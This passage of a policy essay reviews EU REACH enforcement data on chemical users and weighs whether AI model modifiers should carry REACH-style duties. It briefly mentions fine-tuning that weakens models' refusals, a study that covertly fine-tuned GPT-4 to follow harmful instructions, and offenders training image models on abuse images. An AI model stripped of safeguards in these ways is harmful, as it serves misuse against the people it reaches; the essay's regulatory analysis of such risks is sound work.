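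The rate was 31% among wholesalers and retailers, 20% among makers of chemicals and related products, and 8% among makers of metal, electrical and similar goods, who mostly use chemicals that others have made.

The two projects tested different duties at different kinds of firm, so the drop from 67% to 18% is not evidence of six years of progress. REF-5 was also an easy test. Inspectors checked that safe-use information existed, that firms passed it on and that the documents agreed with one another. They did not check whether the information was correct, clear or useful.

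While preparing material for the inspectors, ECHA staff reviewed 50 chemical safety reports covering 42 substances and examined 82 exposure scenarios. They found wrong estimates of exposure, models applied to situations they weren't built for, and protective measures too vague to follow. Some reports had no exposure assessment at all. Others hadn't been updated after the EU changed the substance's official hazard classification. ECHA didn't publish how many of the 50 were defective or choose them at random, so the review doesn't provide an error rate. But ECHA concluded that the quality was too poor to support confidence in the reports' conclusions.

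Firms pass these faults on to their customers. In 63% of the 190 cases that inspectors could compare, the scenarios a firm sent to its customers were an exact copy of those in its safety report. Copying helped firms pass REF-5 because inspectors were looking for consistency, and the documents were consistent even when both contained the same mistake.

The inspectors also complained that some scenarios came only in English or in a poor translation, and that many relied on standard phrases too general for a recipient to apply. They said users could not verify some conditions, such as an extraction system's percentage efficiency. The "90% extraction" in the earlier spraying example is one such condition, because a workshop owner can see that the fan is running but not whether it removes 90% of the vapour or 70%.

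The number of scenarios was another obstacle. About three-quarters of suppliers sent every customer the same set, whatever the customer did with the substance. A third of the data sheets had more than ten scenarios attached, and a few had more than 50. Of the sheets with several scenarios, 64% had a table of contents. With the other 36%, users had to read through all the scenarios to find their own.

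REF-5 covered substances, so it also left out the extended data sheets that formulators write for mixtures. Many users depend most on these sheets because they buy mixtures, as when a car workshop buys paint rather than butyl acetate. Inspectors who happened to see such sheets said they were poor, lacked required information or did not cover the recipient's use. Formulators' answers suggest that the industry's newer tools were not widely used. Of those that prepared mixtures, 78% worked the safety advice into the main part of the sheet, and only 6% used the ready-made SUMI sheets or similar templates from trade associations.

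### What users did with the information

The table gives REF-5's main results for end users. The number of firms varies because inspectors could leave some questions unanswered.

| Finding | Firms with an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received no extended safety data sheet | 519 | 24% |
| Had no exposure scenario and had not asked the supplier why | 131 | 92% |
| Said the scenarios they received were relevant to their use | 381 | 98% |
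| Followed the supplier's conditions without changes | 328 | 75% |
| Had records of what they had put in place | 353 | 71% |
| Worked outside the supplier's conditions | 364 | 10% |
| Had a use that was not an identified use | 381 | 3% |

Suppliers are usually the first at fault when an extended safety data sheet is missing. Nearly all users without one had an ordinary safety data sheet, so they had some safety information. But in about a tenth of these cases, workers had no information on safe use. Hardly any of the firms had asked for the missing sheet, though one email would have been enough.

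Firms that did receive exposure scenarios did better. Three-quarters followed the conditions as written. The other quarter said they had used scaling, a surprisingly large share for a method that depends on the supplier providing a formula. Almost half had added safety measures of their own.

The weakest result was among users whose work did not match the supplier's exposure scenario. About 36 of the 364 firms (10 per cent) were in this position, and only one of them had written its own chemical safety report because of the mismatch. Roughly a dozen more had a use that the supplier hadn't identified, and a handful had an identified use but no scenario for it. No firm in these two groups had written a report.

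This doesn't mean that 35 firms were breaking the law. Some may have been exempt because they used less than a tonne a year or were developing a product. Others may still have been within the 12 months that REACH allows, or waiting for the supplier to assess their use. ECHA seems to have recognised this, because it lists the 10% under "other findings" and only the smaller groups among the infringements. Being outside the conditions also doesn't mean that workers were in danger, since a supplier's scenario can be stricter than the safe level requires.

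Even so, with only one report among 36 firms, the option of assessing one's own use, which gives REACH much of its flexibility, was almost unused.

### Telling the supplier

REF-5 shows whether formulators and distributors of chemicals report back to their suppliers, but not whether end users do.

Of 258 such firms, 43% had come across a use that their supplier's identified uses did not cover. Of the 110 that then answered a follow-up question, 70% had not told the supplier. Firms have the right to tell a supplier about a use but are not required to.

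The same kinds of firm behaved very differently where REACH requires reporting. In 18% of cases they judged some of the recommended protective measures inappropriate or unnecessary, and only one of the 45 that answered the follow-up had not informed its supplier. Another 14% had information that belonged in the data sheet they had received, and three of the 35 that answered had not passed it on. Suppliers generally replied, and most sent an updated sheet.

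Firms nearly always reported when they had to and usually didn't when they had a choice. The difference may be partly due to under-recording, since a firm that tells an inspector it withheld a safety problem is admitting a breach, while a firm that didn't report an uncovered use has nothing to hide. Unreported safety problems are therefore probably under-recorded. The numbers are also small. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that, if these rules were copied for AI, a right to inform a model's developer would probably produce few reports, even if using it cost nothing.

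### Notices to ECHA

The small number of notices that users have sent to ECHA is consistent with these findings. Between May 2011 and December 2018, 422 firms sent only 1,132 notices. In the last six months of that period, just 40 firms sent 177, an average of more than four each. Firms in France, Germany, Italy and Spain sent 153 of those. Firms are most likely to send notices if they have specialist staff who know about the duty and check their chemicals one by one.

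According to the Council of the EU's *Chemicals* page, the EU's chemical industry has 29,000 companies. If a tenth of them worked outside their suppliers' conditions, as in REF-5, that would be 2,900 firms. Many could lawfully avoid giving notice, for example by adopting the supplier's conditions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2,900 and 422. The comparison also leaves out downstream users outside the chemical industry, such as garages, electroplaters, printers and cleaning firms, so the total number of users must be much higher than 29,000.

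### How far the REF-5 figures can be trusted

Each country in REF-5 decided how many firms to visit and which roles to check, and ECHA warns that the results may not represent the European market. Poland and Slovenia made 162 of the 519 inspections of users, nearly a third, while the United Kingdom, then still a member state, reported only one inspection of any kind. Only 11% of the inspected users were micro-firms, the smallest size class, although most EU businesses are that small. If micro-firms comply less well with REACH, the published figures understate non-compliance. But inspectors often choose firms where they expect problems, which would make the figures overstate it.

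Many of the answers also came from the firms themselves. The 98% that found their scenarios relevant said so to an inspector, and saying otherwise invited further questions. In a study for the chemical industry's research programme, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2022) still saw "a lack of knowledge" about how well information on safe use travels up and down the supply chain.

Inspectors mostly responded to infringements with advice. They gave verbal advice 246 times and written advice 231 times, issued 111 administrative orders, imposed 28 fines and took 77 other measures. (These add up to 693. ECHA gives a total of 665, which matches the sum without the fines.) Fines made up about 4% of the measures, and nobody faced prosecution. This leniency was partly deliberate, since the project mainly aimed to make firms aware of their duties. A third of the follow-up work was also unfinished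 when countries sent in their results, so some penalties may have come later.

### Permits for the most dangerous substances

REACH has a stricter regime, called authorisation, for substances such as carcinogens and chemicals that persist and build up in living things. ECHA first places "substances of very high concern" on a candidate list. The European Commission then moves some of them to Annex XIV and sets a "sunset date" for each. After that date, nobody may use the substance, or sell it for use, without a permit or an exemption.

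An applicant for a permit must show either that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The Commission grants permits for particular uses and sets a review date and conditions on equipment, protective clothing and monitoring.

A supplier's permit can also cover its customers. An electroplater that buys chromium trioxide, for example, may rely on the supplier's permit if it follows the conditions (Article 56(2)) and notifies ECHA within three months of the first delivery (Article 66). If its use doesn't fit the conditions, it must change the use to meet them, obtain its own permit or stop. It can't write its own safety report and carry on, as a solvent user can when an ordinary exposure scenario doesn't fit.

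In 2021, inspectors from 28 countries checked compliance with REACH's authorisation rules in an enforcement project called REF-9. They made 690 inspections at 516 firms, counting each substance checked at a firm as a separate inspection. ECHA's *REF-9 project report on enforcement of compliance with REACH authorisation obligations* (2023) analyses the 502 inspections, at 404 firms, in which inspectors confirmed that the substance was on the authorisation list and still in use or on sale. The firm was a downstream user in 90% of these 502 inspections.

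Inspectors found no valid permit, pending application or exemption in only 3% of cases, but they found at least one breach in 40% of inspections. In 26% the user wasn't following the conditions of the permit, in 26% it had not applied suitable measures to control the risks, and in 20% the notification to ECHA had a problem. These groups overlap. For example, a plater without the required extraction breaks both of the first two rules.

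The most common failure was in monitoring, such as measuring chromium in the workshop air, which 30% of users had not arranged as required. Around 20% had not met the conditions on working methods and risk control, and 17% had not provided the required protective equipment.

ECHA says 40% is higher than inspectors usually find under EU chemicals law. It gives as reasons that several large permits for chromium trioxide had taken effect only in December 2020, weeks before the inspections began, and that users had no comprehensive guidance. The rate may also be higher than in REF-5 because inspectors could compare a permit's specific conditions with what they saw in the workshop, while in REF-5 they largely compared documents with other documents. If they had judged ordinary exposure scenarios as strictly, REF-5's 18% might well have been higher.

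The compliance rate also does not reflect one way the regime works. A main purpose of authorisation is to encourage firms to replace dangerous substances, but inspections of firms that had already done so were among the 188 left out of the analysis.

Much of the failure began with suppliers. In 35% of inspections at downstream users, essential information from the permit had not reached the user in the data sheet, and in many of these cases the user received it only after an inspector intervened. Suppliers are supposed to revise the sheet "without delay" when the Commission grants a permit. ECHA describes the finding as alarming, because a permit can hardly protect workers at a customer's site if the customer has never seen its conditions.

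### Imports, poison centres and data sheets

Firms that buy chemicals from outside the EU have duties as importers. In 2024, inspectors in 29 countries carried out 2,603 checks on imports for the REF-12 project, many of them together with customs officers. ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) found that importers had failed to meet their registration duties for 7% of the substances imported on their own and 32% of those imported in mixtures.

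Mixtures do worse partly because importers may not know what is in them. A finished coating may contain ten substances, each of which may need a registration, and its maker may prefer not to disclose the recipe. The Forum thinks the likely cause is that companies in the importing countries don't know the EU's registration rules. Inspectors also checked 21 imports of substances that need a permit. The permit was missing or had expired in four cases, but the sample is too small to support a rate.

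In a separate check of formulators' duties to poison centres, inspectors in 18 countries examined 1,597 hazardous mixtures and found that 19% had not been notified, according to Indian Chemical News' *One in 5 hazardous mixtures not reported to Poison Centres* (2026). If someone swallows one of the unreported mixtures, the poison centre may be unable to look up what it contains.

Safety data sheets remain a problem too. *The impact of information gaps in the supply chain on environmental exposure* (2025), published by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, describes deficiencies as common and gives a figure of up to 52%. This may simply repeat the 52% in REF-2, so it isn't evidence that nothing has improved. REF-9 gives a more recent indication, but only for authorised substances. About 10% of the sheets that users of these substances had received lacked critical information on working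 conditions or protective equipment, and about 20% lacked the permit's additional conditions or monitoring requirements.

### ECHA's 2026 review and the abandoned revision

ECHA has to report every five years on how REACH is working. Its latest report, from June 2026, covers 2021 to 2025. A summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, *ECHA releases five year operation report on REACH and CLP regulations*, lists ten coordinated enforcement projects in that period, with more than 20,000 inspections and over 1,000 inspectors trained. It reports high rates of non-compliance for safety data sheets, online sales and imported products.

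The report is more positive about the system as a whole. ECHA now identifies substances that need regulatory action faster than it used to, and it has screened all the dossiers for substances made or imported in large volumes. But users depend on the quality of those dossiers, and the review found persistent problems with it. ECHA evaluated over 10,000 dossiers in five years and issued 1,198 decisions, in which it demanded 6,693 more pieces of information. Certifico's *Report on the operation of REACH and CLP 2026* (2026), which reproduces ECHA's own summary, mentions a lack of timely updates to registrations. ECHA's staff had seen the same problem during REF-5, when some safety reports still relied on old hazard classifications.

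A revision of REACH might have dealt with some of this. Ideas for it included a compulsory digital format for the information in safety data sheets, more use of restrictions instead of permits, and stronger enforcement. After REF-5, ECHA also recommended that the Commission consider a binding format for exposure scenarios, which, unlike data sheets, have no fixed layout. The Commission decided in April 2026 not to propose the revision, so downstream users' duties stay as they are.

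Smaller changes are still going ahead. The Commission can amend REACH's annexes without reopening the law. Since 2023, a revised annex has explicitly required suppliers to include a permit's additional conditions and monitoring requirements in the data sheet, the items most often missing in REF-9. In June 2026, the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to simplify the labelling rules for chemicals. EU Chemicals Platform's *Towards a stronger European Chemicals Agency (ECHA)* (2026) reports another provisional deal that month, on a separate law for the agency's governance and mandate. Neither deal is aimed at downstream users' duties to compare their use with the supplier's assessment or to write their own assessment.

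### Why the results are weak

Poor information is the explanation with the most direct evidence. ECHA's staff found faults in the safety reports, inspectors found vague and untranslated exposure scenarios, and in REF-9 a third of the inspected users hadn't received the information they needed. Users can't follow conditions they haven't been given, and even when they have them, they can't confirm that they meet a condition if they have no way to measure it.

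But better documents would not solve everything. REF-9 allows a loose comparison between downstream users and firms that held their own permits, based on only 38 inspections of the permit holders' own uses. The permit holders knew the conditions exactly because they had taken part in the assessment that produced them, yet they met most conditions in 80–90% of cases and the additional conditions in about 70%. Downstream users met the conditions on working methods, protective equipment and additional measures in roughly 80–83% of cases, so the permit holders did better overall, but not by much. REF-5 found that 92% of users without a scenario had never asked for one, which also suggests that many of them didn't think they needed one.

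The size of the firms may be part of the reason. ECHA observes that downstream users often lack the expertise to realise they should ask for better information, and a garage with four employees has nobody whose job is to read a 60-page attachment. ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an action plan for small and medium-sized firms, a new section of its website and a first focus group, so the agency evidently thinks they need help. Yet registrants, the firms at the top of the chain, did worse in REF-5 even though they were larger on average. Inspectors recorded 126 infringements at 302 registrants and 85 at 519 users. These figures aren't directly comparable because registrants have more duties to breach, but small users can't be blamed for the defective safety reports, which were the registrants' own.

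A shortage of inspectors is harder to assess. The joint projects made 20,000 inspections in five years, which is 4,000 a year, or about 130 for each participating country. At that rate, inspecting each of the 29,000 firms in the chemical industry once, and no other firms, would take over seven years. Countries also carry out inspections outside the joint projects, so a firm's actual chance of being inspected is somewhat higher.

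Inspectors' knowledge may matter as much as their numbers. Many permit conditions overlap with workplace safety law, and in REF-9 REACH inspectors often didn't know that law well enough to check those conditions. The Forum is now preparing REF-15, in which REACH and workplace safety inspectors will work together, according to *Forum 52 strengthening EU chemical enforcement and collaboration*, a summary of the Forum's March 2026 meeting by the compliance company Freyr Solutions. Labour inspectors had already joined most of REF-5's visits to users, but cooperation is the main purpose of REF-15.

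Low penalties are the explanation with the least evidence for or against it. REF-9 led to 254 enforcement measures, including 17 fines and ten criminal complaints or referrals to a prosecutor. This was a tougher response than in REF-5, but most of the measures were still advice and orders. Neither report gives the size of the fines or compares countries that punish heavily with those that don't. Fines also don't help a workshop that wants to comply but can't understand its data sheet. Repeated checks alone don't seem to reduce non-compliance quickly. In four Forum projects that covered restricted substances, mainly in consumer goods such as jewellery, non-compliance stayed between 16% and 20%. However, inspectors look for risky products, which would keep the rate up even if the market as a whole improved.

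One episode suggests that users will do the work when they have enough to lose. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a permit under which suppliers had covered many users of chromium trioxide. Users who wanted to go on plating then needed their own permits, and so many applied that ECHA's committees fell badly behind. CIRS Group reports about 230 applications over the five years to 2025, nearly 90% of them for the group of chromium compounds that includes chromium trioxide. A permit application demands far more than a downstream user's safety report, because it must also cover alternatives and often the economic case. These firms would have had to give up the chemical if they had done nothing, whereas a firm in REF-5 that ignored a mismatch with its supplier's scenario could in most cases expect nothing worse than advice from an inspector.

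## The case for giving model modifiers similar duties, premise by premise

Inspectors found that many chemical users did little with the safety information they received. That is a reason to be careful about copying REACH's paperwork, but it doesn't settle whether people who modify AI models should have similar duties.

### The duties assembled

The table adapts five REACH duties to the hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own letters to patients.

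| Duty | Source in REACH | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Record the base model and the change | Article 36 | Keep the base model's exact version, the training settings, a description of the letters and a copy of the new weights |
| Check the developer's stated conditions | Article 37 | Find out whether the developer assessed fine-tuning on medical text, and for what use |
| Assess only what differs | Annex XII | Put the same questions to both models and investigate the differences |
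| Notify an authority when outside the conditions | Article 38 | Send a short notice naming the base model, the change and the use |
| Report new hazards to the developer | Article 34 | Tell the developer if training on ordinary letters made the model recommend urgent care less often |

Every modifier covered by the rule would keep the record, check the conditions and report hazards. Only those outside the conditions would have to do an assessment or send a notice. Nobody would need permission to release a model. As under REACH, modifiers would keep their assessments and show them to an inspector on request.

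For this to work, developers would have to state which changes they had assessed. A developer might state that it had tested the model for use in chat after fine-tuning on customer service conversations mixed with a supplied set of safety examples. That description would not cover the hospital's letters. If a developer stated no conditions, modifiers would have to notify the authority of every change. In such cases, the rule could require modifiers to assess their changes but not to notify the authority.

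The argument for the rule has five premises:

1. Changes to a model create risks that its developer did not assess.
2. The modifier is better placed than the developer to see those risks.
3. The modifier has the information and the means to assess them.
4. An authority can find the modifier and check its work.
5. The benefit of the duties exceeds the burden.

The argument depends on all five premises. For example, someone who thinks no authority could find the modifiers can accept the other four and still reject the rule.

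### Changes create risks the developer did not assess

The fine-tuning experiments support this premise best, because training on ordinary examples weakened models' refusals even though nobody intended it. Modifiers can also make a model more capable than the one its developer tested. Williams and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others on improving models after their original training. Getting the same improvement from extra training compute would have taken more than five times as much compute for most of the changes studied, and more than twenty times as much for many. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

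There is less evidence that modifiers have caused actual harm. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that assessments of open models should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools such as search engines and closed models. By that standard, a fine-tuned model that answers a dangerous question adds little risk if people could find the answer in any library.

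Missing records probably explain part of the scarcity. News reports usually describe what someone did with an AI product, not whether anyone had altered the model inside it. The evidence on child abuse images is now much better. The UK government's factsheet on child abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, then sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, found a web page linking to models that featured the likeness of 128 named victims.

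These modifiers are criminals and would ignore a duty to compare test results. For well-meaning modifiers, the evidence is still mostly experimental. It shows that some harmless-looking changes have serious effects, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. This is enough to justify asking for a comparison, but not to justify presuming that every modified model is dangerous. A duty to assess only what differs also fits the idea of marginal risk. Anyone can already download the base model, so the comparison measures what the modifier added.

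### The modifier is better placed to see them

Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should depend on who controls a system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can act. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall them or watch how people use them. Teichmann argues that the burden then shifts to whoever takes and deploys the model.

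Foresight is more evenly divided between developers and modifiers. A developer can foresee that a language model might produce disinformation or help someone write malware, but not that a particular hospital's letters hardly mention chest pain, perhaps because patients with chest pain go straight to the emergency department and never receive a letter. The hospital could know this and work out that a model trained on the letters might learn to treat chest pain as rare.

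However, the same experiments that show small changes can be dangerous also show that modifiers don't anticipate the danger. The developer usually has a safety team and knows the training data. If it could observe a thousand fine-tunes that went wrong, it would learn patterns that no single hospital could.

The developer of a closed model can monitor fine-tuning to some extent, because customers do it on the developer's servers. The developer can still miss things. Williams and colleagues mention a study in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service so that it acted on harmful instructions. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see how others modify it unless someone reports the changes.

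The premise also requires only that modifiers can observe the effect of a change afterwards, not that they can predict it. The hospital can do this because it has both models, the letters and the patients' questions. The developer can share much of its general knowledge by publishing a list of tests. It is much harder for the hospital to share its knowledge with the developer, because that knowledge consists largely of confidential letters.

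The premise is weaker for people who publish a model without using it. A student who uploads an adapter knows what she changed but not how it will be used, while a company that later builds the adapter into a product knows the use but may not know the training data. It would make sense for the student to record the change and pass the record on, and for the company to assess the use. REACH divides the work between formulators and end users in much the same way.

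### The modifier has the information and the means to assess them

Open weights make the comparison easier in one respect, because the hospital can keep a copy of the base model for as long as it likes. A customer of a closed model may lose access to the base model when the provider retires it.

Even a small comparison can be useful. Suppose the hospital writes 100 descriptions of symptoms and gives them to both models. In the audit record mentioned earlier, fine-tuning cut a model's rate of recommending urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. At the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would detect a fall that large about nine times in ten. Smaller changes take many more descriptions to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 29% to 27%, the hospital would need nearly 8,000.

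Lack of information is a bigger obstacle for modifiers than lack of computing power. An open-weight model comes without a sale or delivery, so its developer has no occasion to send a safety document with it, and a modifier can't check its change against conditions it has never seen.

For most purposes, developers can publish documentation instead of delivering it to each modifier, since one web page reaches everyone who downloads the model. But someone has to require them to publish it. Williams and colleagues accept that duties on modifiers may need a matching duty on original developers to share documentation. In the EU, this would mean narrowing the exemption that frees many open-weight developers from documenting their models for others. Without such a change, the premise is false for much of the market.

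Lack of expertise is also a problem. Williams and colleagues worry that demanding work, such as writing a full safety argument, would be done less well if many more firms had to do it. Evidence from REACH supports this worry, since hardly any of the firms that inspectors found operating outside their supplier's conditions had written their own report for that reason. Rerunning a published set of tests is simpler than estimating how much solvent a worker breathes, and software can do most of it. But someone still has to decide what a changed score means, and a small firm might not know whether to worry if its model refused 4% fewer harmful requests.

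Modifiers also can't lawfully run every test. A tester can only find out whether an image model can produce child abuse images by trying to make one, which is a crime. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* explains that this liability had prevented developers from safety testing their models, and announces a measure to allow it. The resulting defence lets a minister permit particular organisations to do such tests. A two-person company that fine-tunes image models for advertising is unlikely to be among them. The original developer or an approved laboratory would have to test for dangers like this and for biological weapons. The modifier could then be responsible only for hazards that an ordinary business can lawfully and safely examine.

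### An authority can find the modifier and check its work

Anyone can copy a model for free, and every copy works as well as the original. A workshop that wants more solvent has to buy it, so an inspector can trace the solvent through invoices. When the pharmacy company merged three models on its own computers, it created no invoices for an inspector to check.

An authority could start with products instead of models. It can see that the pharmacy company sells an assistant and ask for the record of what is inside it. REACH inspectors similarly visit firms. The check could be better than it is for chemicals. REACH inspectors have complained that users couldn't verify the efficiency of an extraction system, but an inspector with a model's saved weights and the test questions could rerun the comparison and should get nearly the same result.

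The number of models is a more serious difficulty. If all 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit worked full-time on checking records, at one a week each, they would check about 1,700 a year. They would need more than 170 years to get through the 300,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If only one modifier in a hundred had to send a notice, they could check all 3,000 notices in under two years. The premise therefore depends on a narrow notification duty, and on developers describing their assessed conditions broadly enough that most modifiers fall inside them.

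Malicious modifiers won't comply, however narrow the duty is. Someone who removes a model's refusals to sell it to fraudsters won't send a notice. Defenders can answer that this is true of most safety laws, and that nobody expects REACH's user duties to stop a poisoner. That answer is weaker for AI, because one uploaded model can serve thousands of criminals, whereas a poisoner's chemical gets used up. The rule would help a little, because an authority could act against a publisher for lacking the required record, without first proving what the model was for. But for deliberate misuse, governments would have to rely mainly on criminal law, removal from model hubs, and safeguards that survive modification.

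Modifiers outside the EU are easier to deal with when a European business uses their work. REACH makes the importer of a chemical responsible for it. A similar rule for AI could require a Belgian company that uses a model modified in Brazil to obtain the record or do the comparison itself. The company would have the modified weights and could usually download the base model. The rule wouldn't cover a person in Belgium who downloads the Brazilian model to use at home.

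### The benefit exceeds the burden

A check is worth doing if the chance of a fault, multiplied by the chance that the check finds it and the harm it would cause, is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose the hospital's comparison costs €3,000 and would find half of all serious faults, and that a serious fault would cause €500,000 of harm. The comparison pays for itself if more than 1.2% of such modifications have a serious fault:

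€3,000 ÷ (0.5 × €500,000) = 0.012

To use invented figures, an adapter that makes a model write in rhyme might do €500 of harm at worst, so a €3,000 check on it would cost more than the harm it could prevent. Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on how the model will be used. The premise therefore can't hold for every modification, and the dispute is over which ones it does hold for.

Small firms and hobbyists have the most to lose from a badly drafted duty. Williams and colleagues note that regulation tends to burden small companies more, and that about half of the technology start-ups that reached a billion-dollar valuation in 2024 were AI-related. Some modifiers might leave the market, which would favour large developers. Others might ignore the rule if they thought nobody would check. Even a light duty would take a lot of time in total. If recording the change to each model took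 two hours, covering the 300,000 Qwen derivatives would take 600,000 hours, or around 350 years of full-time work, much of it on models that hardly anyone uses.

Open-source developers have made related objections for years. In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other organisations asked EU lawmakers to clarify that developing open-source components together and posting them in public repositories would not make people subject to the AI Act's duties. Contributors to such projects are often volunteers with no compliance staff. During the debate over California's SB 1047, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that the bill would hold original developers responsible for other people's misuse, although no developer can predict every use of a model.

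Li's objection to making the original developer responsible for everything partly supports duties on modifiers. But many open-source developers modify someone else's model and publish the result, so the duties would cover them too. Teichmann describes this dilemma for the AI Act's open-source exemption, which could deter useful work if it is too narrow and leave powerful models unregulated if it is too broad.

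A rule could reduce the burden by treating hobbyists and businesses differently. Someone who publishes a model for free might only have to name the base model and describe the change, and training software could fill in most of this information. A business that deploys the model would have to do the comparison. Modifications that never leave a developer's computer could be exempt, much as REACH exempts some product development from the safety report.

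It is still unclear whether the benefit would exceed the remaining burden, and this is the least supported of the five premises. Nobody seems to have measured how often routine fine-tuning causes serious faults in working products, and Williams and colleagues list the economic effects of such rules as a subject for further research. REACH inspections don't settle the question either, since they measured whether firms complied, not how many injuries compliance prevented.

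### Williams, Schuett and Anderljung: the developer first

Partly because of these doubts, Williams and colleagues want governments to start by publishing voluntary guidance now and making sure that any law on original developers requires them to plan for modification. They would add duties on modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm.

Their suggested guidance for modifiers resembles the REACH-style duties without the authority. A modifier should

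- choose base models whose developers provide documentation, accept incident reports and publish a policy on responsible use,
- update the documentation to reflect its changes,
- avoid changes that are likely to increase risk, and report any incidents, and
- assess the model if it suspects that risk has increased, and deploy it only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Original developers should explain which changes are likely to be risky, recommend tests, label versions clearly and warn modifiers when something seems wrong. Governments could publish all this as guidance without passing a law, and use it to try out requirements before making them compulsory. Courts might also consult it when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Its obvious weakness is that busy modifiers can ignore it. Experience under REACH is a reason for concern, since most of the chemical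 firms that knew of an uncovered use and were free to stay silent about it did so.

Original developers would have more extensive legal duties. A developer would have to consider how others might change its model, work out which changes would make the risk unacceptable, and add safeguards where feasible. For a closed model, this could mean vetting customers, limiting how they fine-tune, and monitoring the results. The developer's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use) could also leave a margin for later improvements to the model.

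Williams and colleagues start with developers because these firms are generally well resourced, several already take some of these steps, and the law would cover far fewer companies. They also set out the drawbacks. Developers might forbid modification altogether, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them. A developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company isn't allowed to do. Many of the measures are also impractical for open models. Once the weights are public, a developer can't vet customers or limit fine-tuning, so its duty would mostly be to test modified versions before release, build in safeguards that are hard to remove, and publish warnings.

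If duties on modifiers did prove necessary, they would apply only to people who modify a regulated model. The modifier must also have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or have another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much greater ability at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of compute in the modification.

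A modifier in this group would register with an authority and describe the base model, the change and the intended use. It would then have to show that the change did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it had dealt with the risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted environment. It could do this by showing that the original safety case still holds, much as a chemical user shows that its work stays within the supplier's exposure scenario.

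This proposal and a REACH-style rule differ mainly in how they treat people who have no particular reason for concern. The hospital would have no duties under the proposal, because it trained on ordinary letters and expected no problems. A REACH-style rule would require it to check for problems anyway. Williams and colleagues' proposal is much cheaper and probably catches most people who knowingly take risks, but it would miss the accidental damage that the fine-tuning experiments revealed.

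### Hacker and Holweg: test both models

Hacker and Holweg would cover more modifiers than Williams and colleagues but ask less of most of them. The AI Act currently gives modifiers either a provider's full duties or none, and they propose replacing this with two tracks. Someone who makes a substantial modification, as judged by compute or a scan of likely consequences, would carry out a risk evaluation before release, in proportion to the change. Someone who makes a minor one would only need to analyse the consequences internally and produce some documentation, and liability law would deal with any harm.

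They also want the original developer and the modifier to share the testing. The developer would test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it, then compare the two models on the same tests. Suppose a chatbot that decides who can get car insurance treats some groups of customers unfairly. If the base model gives the same unfair answers, the fault lies with its developer. If only the modified model does, the modifier's own data probably caused the problem.

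Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public repository where developers could deposit unmodified copies of their models, so that such comparisons would be possible years later. A developer that didn't deposit a copy might face a legal presumption that its model had caused the harm. It could rebut the presumption with documents, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. Hacker and Holweg accept that the presumption would need new legislation. Open-weight developers would give up little by depositing a copy, because their weights are already public, and the copy would protect modifiers if a developer later took an old version down.

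A second voluntary register would list modified models and their main features. Hacker and Holweg hope it would signal responsible practice and help firms learn from one another. A voluntary register would probably attract careful firms and miss the ones an authority most needs to find.

Small firms could use a simpler procedure made up of the scan of consequences, an established code of conduct and template documents. Their liability for harm would stay the same, which Hacker and Holweg think is right.

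The table compares the two proposals with the REACH-style rule.

| | REACH-style rule | Williams and colleagues | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Professional modifiers, with lighter duties for hobbyists | Original developers first, then a few modifiers if needed | All modifiers, in two tracks |
| Records | Required | Voluntary for most modifiers | Required |
| Assessment | If outside the developer's conditions | If there is reason to suspect unacceptable risk | Tests for substantial changes, a scan for minor ones |
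| Contact with an authority | Notice if outside the conditions | Registration for the few covered | Voluntary register |
| Telling the developer about hazards | Required | Voluntary | Expected as part of joint testing |

Neither proposal has become law. In an article published in June 2026, Teichmann writes that guidance is still urgently needed on when a fine-tuner becomes a provider. Teichmann suggests asking how far the model's behaviour has changed and whether its new purpose is high-risk.

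### Product liability

Governments could make modifiers pay for the harm they cause, rather than inspect them in advance. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available, as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider would also be a new manufacturer. Very few fine-tuners would then count as manufacturers on the Commission's one-third reading, but many more would on Hacker and Holweg's own reading, which includes the scan of consequences.

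Under the directive, courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, in some cases where the injured person would otherwise find this too difficult to prove. The modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect is unrelated to the part it modified. This defence is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model, because training may have changed every parameter. In practice, the modifier would have to show that the base model makes the same mistake, which it can do only if it kept a copy of that model. A duty to keep records would therefore protect honest modifiers as well as their customers.

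The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It doesn't cover discrimination or false accusations, which fall under each country's general law on civil wrongs. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so an injured patient couldn't use it against the student who uploaded an adapter as a hobby. The company that built the adapter into a product could still be liable.

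National law may also require modifiers to act on warnings. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had a duty to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat people who fine-tune language models similarly. If they are right, a developer or modifier that had received a hazard report couldn't plead ignorance. Unless the law required testing, the same rule might discourage a firm from testing its model, since the results could become evidence against it.

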